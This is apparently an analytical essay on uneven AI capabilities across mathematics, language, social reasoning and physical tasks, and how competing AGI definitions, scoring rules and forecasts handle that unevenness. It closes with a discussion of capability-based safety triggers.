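The term is a useful warning against inferring one ability from another, but it explains nothing by itself. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, goes further, and told The Indian Express that AI has many skills but no general intelligence. The same article cited ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that current systems are poor at tasks they have not seen before. Within six months, Astra had made that example out of date. Chollet may still be right that the skills are separate, but he now needs different evidence.

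### Five explanations and their predictions

Researchers and commentators usually explain the unevenness in one of five ways. Each makes a prediction that the others do not:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Missing grounding | A weak domain improves when a system gets corrections from that domain, and more text helps little |
| Scarce data | Recordings and descriptions close the gap, even if the system never acts |
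| No automatic checks | Within any domain, the tasks that a program can mark improve first |
| Slow hardware | Systems do much better in simulation than with real machines |
| Less investment | A neglected domain catches up once companies spend money on it |

The October manuscripts are useful for comparing explanations for uneven performance, because the same model was strong at finding proofs and weak at explaining them. Hardware cannot be the reason, and neither can a shortage of data, since libraries are full of clearly written mathematics. The lack of automatic checks would explain the gap, because a program can check a proof but cannot tell whether a reader will follow it. A difference in investment would also explain it, if OpenAI cared less about the writing.

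The checking explanation doesn't fit computer use well. A program can often check whether a file has been saved or a form sent, without a robot, yet in 2025 this domain was about two years behind. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of METR's two benchmarks for computer use, traced 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Scarce data is a plausible cause, since text contains very little about exactly where to click. Another is missing grounding, in this case in the screen rather than the physical world. Performance was improving quickly, which suggests that developers could supply whatever was missing.

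Self-driving is even harder to explain. Tesla's software gets its data from real roads, cameras in customers' cars have recorded an enormous amount of driving, and the company has invested in the problem for years. If a lack of grounding, data or investment were what held systems back, we would expect fast progress here, but this was the slowest domain METR examined. Slow hardware fits better as an explanation, because a car has to be tested in real time and a mistake can kill someone.

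However, self-driving was also the only domain in which METR measured performance in the real world rather than on a benchmark. Benchmark tasks take little effort to run and score, so reinforcement learning can easily improve performance on them. Perhaps progress is slower on real tasks in every domain, and METR saw this only in self-driving because it measured real tasks only there. Driving also requires much higher reliability than the 50 percent success rate that defines a time horizon.

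Robots provide a direct test of the hardware explanation, and the results only partly support it. Astra did badly at precise movements in RoboDojo even though the robots were simulated, and the language models in Butter-Bench did badly even though they didn't have to control fine movements. Slow hardware may still be why developers have so little robot data to train on.

AI's progress in mathematics gives some support to the investment explanation. About five years ago, one of OpenAI's models scored 55 percent on a test of school arithmetic, while children aged nine to 12 scored 60 percent. According to Mint, people then expected mathematics to be among the last fields that AI would transform. Companies began to use it for training, and it became one of the first. A ranking of the domains made in 2021 would now be badly wrong, and the same could happen to one made today.

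But companies had a reason to invest in mathematics, because automatic checks make training cheap there. The effects of investment and automatic checking are therefore hard to separate. If companies spent as much on training systems to do housework and progress stayed slow, that would be evidence against the investment explanation and for one of the others.

Social reasoning could help show whether data or automatic checks matter more to models' performance, which is hard to tell in other domains. Data about people are plentiful, since novels, letters and online arguments are full of people's motives and misunderstandings, but there are almost no automatic checks. Models should therefore be nearly as good with people as with mathematics if data matter most, and much worse if checks do. Gong and colleagues' mixed results for reasoning models slightly favour checks, but the comparison needs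 repeating with current models, without a tight limit on the length of answers, and with live people for the models to respond to.

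## What follows for definitions and forecasts of AGI

A model that can prove theorems but cannot clear a table counts as AGI under some definitions and falls far short under others. Definitions differ in which abilities they list and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. These choices can change a forecast by years, or determine whether a safety rule covers a dangerous system in time.

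### Averaging ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard. To count as an AGI, a system must have at least as wide a range of mental abilities as such a person and be at least as good at them. They took ten broad abilities from the theory of human intelligence that grew out of John Carroll's hierarchy, and gave each ability a tenth of the marks. These are their scores for two OpenAI models:

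| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

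GPT-5 scored 57 percent although it could not store new long-term memories. With full marks on the other nine abilities, it would have scored 90 percent despite a zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case, comparing such a system to a person with amnesia, and advise publishing the ten scores along with the total.

Social reasoning counts for little in the total. Theory of mind is one part of on-the-spot reasoning and carries two of the 100 marks, so a system that failed every question on it could still score 98 percent. GPT-5 received both marks. In the sample question, the system has to say whether Mary, who picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. Empathy is scored under common sense, and reading facial expressions under describing images. The two theory-of-mind marks may also be easy to earn without much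 understanding, since Sarangi and Salam found that a small model could master one set of such questions without improving on another.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure a mind, not the quality of its sensors and moving parts. That is a fair reason. Their list still includes some physical reasoning, such as judging whether the events in a video are physically possible or which way to pull a suitcase zip. But a system could score 100 percent without ever having moved an object. Even if the list had an eleventh ability for handling objects, a zero on it would lower GPT-5's score only from 57 to 52 percent.

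The theory behind the list may also have kept such skills off it. Factor analysis misses whatever nearly everyone can do equally well, so a list built from it is likely to leave out everyday physical skills that a machine may lack.

### Averages, minimums and the means between them

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, accepts the ten abilities but objects to averaging them, because an average lets excellent mathematics hide a missing memory. He proposes a family of means. If a system has scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ on *n* abilities, its mean with exponent *p* is

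*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering *p* gives low scores more weight. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores, and at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean. As *p* goes to negative infinity, the result approaches the system's lowest score.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose one system scores 95 in mathematics, 90 in language, 60 with people and 15 with objects, while another scores 65 in all four.

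| Rule | Even system | Uneven system | Uneven system, objects left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 65 | 65 | 82 |
| Geometric mean | 65 | 53 | 80 |
| Harmonic mean | 65 | 38 | 78 |
| Minimum | 65 | 15 | 60 |

The two systems have the same average score, but their minimum scores differ by 50 points. The last column shows that the list of abilities can matter as much as the rule for combining them. If the list omits objects, the uneven system scores higher than the even one under every rule except the minimum. A definition with a strict rule can therefore still be lenient if its list of abilities is short.

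For GPT-5, Fourati starts from a total of 58 percent, one point above the figure in the table of ten abilities. The geometric mean is 16 percent, and the harmonic mean rounds to zero percent. His preferred score is the average of *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24 percent and GPT-4 scores 7 percent.

The 16 percent is partly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean of a set of scores zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, in effect a millionth of full marks. Using a thousandth instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 31 percent, and using a billionth would lower it to about eight percent. Nobody can measure an ability finely enough to choose between these replacement values.

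He also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent on long-term memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its average would rise by only three points, from 58 to 61, but its geometric mean would jump from 16 to about 55. A forecaster who tracked the geometric mean would see years of apparent stagnation, then a leap caused by a modest gain in one ability.

Fourati gives two reasons for penalizing imbalance. The first is that his 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which the Pro version scored about 18 percent. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and needn't match. The second is that human abilities depend on each other, as the positive manifold suggests. However, correlations across people do not show that one ability is useless without the others. The men with severe aphasia in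 Varley and colleagues' study had lost most of their grammar but could still do long division.

The practical case for his approach is better. Many jobs need several abilities at once, and a system that fails at one of them fails at the job. The size of the penalty should then depend on the job. A zero for handling objects doesn't matter for a system that proves theorems but rules out one meant to clean kitchens, so no single value of *p* is right for both.

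### A profile with no total

Google DeepMind's framework avoids the problem by not producing a total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Researchers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

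Social reasoning has a much larger place in this framework than in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. Social cognition covers theory of mind, picking up cues from faces and voices, cooperating, negotiating, and even deceiving and persuading. Physical reasoning has no faculty of its own. Motor control is part of generation, intuitive physics is part of problem solving, and touch is among the senses that the framework leaves for later. A system that cannot handle objects would therefore lose marks in several places. The number of marks lost would depend on how researchers combined the scores within each faculty, so the problem of averaging arises at that level too.

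DeepMind's researchers write that a system which lags behind people in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. In practice, this rule judges a system by its weakest faculty. They describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but few people are above the median on all ten. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, which is at the high end for human tests, only one person in 11 would be. The share would be one in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, and half if they were perfectly correlated. The more kinds of ability there are, the fewer people would pass a test of generality that requires all of them.

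No AI system has a profile yet. The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for social cognition, learning, attention and metacognition. Missing tests are a more serious problem for a minimum score than for an average score, because an untested faculty could be the lowest.

They also argue for testing the whole system, including its tools and memory, and admit that this makes intelligence depend partly on the software around a model. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large the effect can be. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably be less impressed by the higher score, which relied on software that preserved the model's reasoning. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as using a very long working memory in place of long-term memory, and they expect these to fail on tasks that take days or weeks.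 Both views are reasonable, but a forecaster has to know which one a definition is based on.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Some researchers think AGI has already been achieved. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, and a 2026 Nature article in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues claim that the evidence for human-level intelligence in AI is clear. Goldfeder and colleagues respond with a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

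A fairer version of the coffee test would check whether a system can direct someone else's hands through making coffee in a strange kitchen. Defenders of the threshold have a good objection to the original test, which is that a paralysed person would fail it, yet nobody doubts that such a person has general intelligence. A definition that requires hands seems to confuse the mind with the body. A paralysed person could usually still tell a helper what to do, notice when the helper reached for the wrong cupboard, and suggest something else. Results from Butter-Bench, where the language models only had to make the high-level decisions, suggest that the models of 2025 would have done badly at this.

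People who claimed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was an AGI did not specify which abilities an AGI must have. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed the claim, and ARC Prize said that its own results did not show that Astra was an AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A score on abstract games is little evidence of that, and it would not establish that Astra could make coffee or remember next month what a user told it today. The same results could satisfy a definition based on how quickly a system learns the rules of a new game, and someone who uses that definition could still agree with Marcus about the facts.

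The word "most" in OpenAI's definition also means that whether a system qualifies could depend on wages and prices, which can change even if the system doesn't. A system with no physical ability could meet the definition if work at a computer made up most of the economy's value, but it would fail if that share were slightly less than half.

### Jagged AGI and physical AGI

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, defines AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026) as a system that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He points out that this excludes the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Even by this definition, he calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" an AGI, because it still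 falls well short of people in parts of many tasks.

Mollick tried Fable on deliberately varied problems. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a knob and a few lights into a games console. The device had no public instructions, so Fable worked out how to control it from the code of two existing apps, then wrote six games for it. He also told Fable to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to local governments, and read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues.

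The business shows how hard it is to define AGI without requiring an understanding of other people. Reading agendas is computer work, but whether a sales rep will pay for the result, renew the subscription and recommend it to a colleague depends on what sales reps want. A model can write a plausible marketing plan and still be wrong about what they want.

In April 2025, Mollick wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as "Jagged AGI", since they were superhuman in many areas but unreliable enough to need expert supervision (quoted in Willison, 2025). By November 2026, he still used the word "jagged", but he thought that the gaps no longer came from simple errors or invented facts and had become harder to describe. The label stayed the same for 19 months while the systems improved a great deal, so it is of little use for measuring progress.

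His definition also leaves out an area in which Fable 5.2 has improved. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's claim that the model is substantially better than its predecessors at controlling robots, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained on. It unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. On RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark on which Astra had briefly led, it beat most systems built for robots, as well as the other general models that Anthropic compared under the same conditions. If the claim is correct, the model gained some physical skill without specific practice, as the one-capacity view predicts. But Anthropic was describing its own product, and the model may have been trained on similar tasks.

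Robotics researchers have started to use a separate term, physical AGI. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines physical AI as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback under real constraints, and makes physical AGI the long-term aim. The separate term helps distinguish claims about software from claims about physical tasks such as housework. But it doesn't isolate one domain, since the monograph's chapter on physical AGI includes a section on social intelligence, which a home robot would certainly need.

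The definitions treat the two neglected domains as follows:

| Definition | Objects and actions | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No motor skill or touch, some visual reasoning about objects | Theory of mind is worth 2 marks in 100, with more under other headings |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Parts of several faculties | A faculty of its own |
| OpenAI's charter | Only as far as "most" valuable work requires | Only as far as "most" valuable work requires |
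| Mollick | Left out | Left out |
| Wozniak's coffee test | The whole test | Left out |

### Doing without the milestone

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They argue that this is easier to assess than a definition based on performance, which would need an endless list of tests.

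Speed of learning is worth measuring, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because a system may learn new games in minutes but need months of demonstrations to learn to fold a shirt. Researchers would then have to decide whether to average its speeds across kinds of task, take the slowest or report them all. The phrase "any task" also makes the goal at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful, so researchers would still need a list of tests.

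A more radical position is that no such threshold would matter much. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a camp that treats AI as a "normal technology", the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which everyone could see worked and which changed the world at once. In their view, experts would disagree about whether a given system was an AGI, and firms would take decades to reorganise their work around it, as they did with electricity. If a company announced that it had built one, businesses and governments would have no particular reason to act that day.

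This conclusion is consistent with the several-kinds view but does not depend on it. Even if one capacity underlay all reasoning and a machine acquired it overnight, hospitals would still have to rewrite procedures and retrain staff. Someone who believes in four separate competences, meanwhile, may expect one of them to have sudden effects. The argument is strongest for economic change, which requires many organisations to cooperate. It is weaker for harm, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change their procedures. Supporters of the argument reply that capability is not the same as power, and that defenders can use AI too.

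Hendrycks and colleagues, who define AGI by ten abilities, also list systems that could arrive before or after it. These include an AI that can engineer and produce a pandemic virus, one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and one that can do all of AI research without people. None of these needs all ten abilities. For example, a system could attack a power grid without any sense of rhythm, which the definition tests. On this view, a government that waits for AGI may be unprepared if one of these systems arrives first.

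### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has two long-running questions that people often quote as predictions of AGI. One asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, and the other asks about the first "general" AI system. In late July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 and October 2032. Both require a single system to meet every condition on a list:

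| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and a 75th-percentile score on a school mathematics exam after seeing fewer than ten such exams | An average of 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject |
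| Acting | Exploring every room in an old video game after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from written instructions |
| Programming | None | 90% on a set of interview-level problems |

Only the "general" question includes a robotic task, but it also has a much harder conversation test and adds a programming test, so the gap of about four years may not show how far forecasters think physical skill lags behind the rest. The "weakly general" question also limits how many of the exams a model may have seen in training. Developers train models on so much of the internet that a leading model has probably seen more than ten, which could delay a positive answer for a reason unrelated to ability. If that limit pushes back the earlier date, the gap understates the lag in physical skill.

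Subtracting one median from the other is also an unreliable way to estimate the physical lag. Partly different forecasters answer the two questions, and even for a single forecaster, the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the difference. Metaculus could instead ask about two systems that must meet the same conditions, except that one must also build the car.

Both questions use a minimum rule, in which one failure is enough for a negative answer. Their lists of tests cover the four domains very unevenly. Assembling a model car is in some ways easier than working in a stranger's kitchen, because the car comes with instructions and parts that fit, although tiny parts demand more dexterity. The only social test is passing for a person, which rewards imitation more than helping anyone. A positive answer to either question would be evidence about those particular tasks,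 but it would not establish generality in all four domains. The July medians predate the release of Astra and Fable 5.2, so they may have changed since.

### Separate dates for separate domains

A forecaster who takes the several-kinds view can give a date or a probability for each domain and work out what any definition implies. Suppose she thinks that by the end of 2030 the chance of human-level generality is 95 percent in mathematics, 90 percent in language, 60 percent with people and 40 percent with objects. These numbers are invented. The chance of an AGI depends on the definition, and on how closely progress in one domain goes with progress in the others:

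| What the definition requires | Progress unrelated between domains | Progress perfectly linked |
|---|---|---|
| All four domains | 21% | 40% |
| Any three of the four | 68% | 60% |
| Mathematics, language and people | 51% | 60% |
| Mathematics and language | 86% | 90% |

Two people could accept all four of her estimates and still report chances of 21 and 90 percent for "AGI by 2030", because they define AGI differently. Much public disagreement about timelines may have the same cause. Asking each person for a separate date for each capacity would show how much of the disagreement is about AI and how much is about the definition of AGI.

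The columns also show how much forecasts depend on whether reasoning is one capacity. If the definition of AGI requires all four domains, perfectly linked progress raises the chance from 21 to 40 percent. If the definition allows one failure, the link slightly lowers the chance, because linked domains also fail together. However, the link could come from investment rather than shared reasoning.

New evidence should affect the dates differently too. When OpenAI's model proved its theorem about the zeta function, a forecaster with a single date for AGI had to decide how much earlier to make it. A forecaster with four dates could move the one for mathematics much earlier, then estimate how much transfer to expect in other areas. The training experiments give her some reason to bring programming and science forward as well, but much less reason to bring housework forward. Robots' performance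 in homes they have never entered is better evidence for housework. A composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can't show this difference because it gives each model only one number.

### Triggers for safety measures

Companies and governments may want a rule that imposes extra precautions once a system becomes capable enough. A rule tied to AGI could miss dangerous systems and burden harmless ones. If AGI requires a minimum score on every ability, the rule would not cover a system that could disable a power grid but could not remember last week's conversation. A rule based on an average score would catch some dangerous systems and miss others. With Hendrycks and colleagues' scores and a threshold of 80 percent, a system with full marks on seven abilities and zero on the other three would score 70 percent and be exempt, even if those seven were all that a cyberattack required. This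 rule could also require expensive precautions for a well-rounded but harmless system.

A trigger for each dangerous capability is more direct. Regulators would ask whether a system can carry out a cyberattack or help to make a virus, and apply precautions suited to that danger. The kinds of generality still matter because they help to show what limits a system's ability to cause harm. Producing a virus requires laboratory work as well as knowledge of biology, so weak physical skill is a barrier to a machine acting alone. It is much less of a barrier if a person with laboratory training follows the machine's instructions, so a rule that relied on poor robotics for protection would leave the easiest route open.

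Separate triggers also have drawbacks. Each needs its own test, and a list may omit a danger nobody has thought of. Training for one purpose can change other abilities too. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics made one model better at using software tools and another worse. A developer that retests only the domain it meant to improve could miss a gain in another domain. After any large gain, it would be safer to repeat the tests for every dangerous capability.

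The same precaution applies when only the software around a model changes, since Astra's scores depended heavily on that software. After its system passes every test, a company could make it far more capable by adding a better memory, without training anything. A trigger that counts only new models would not cover that change.
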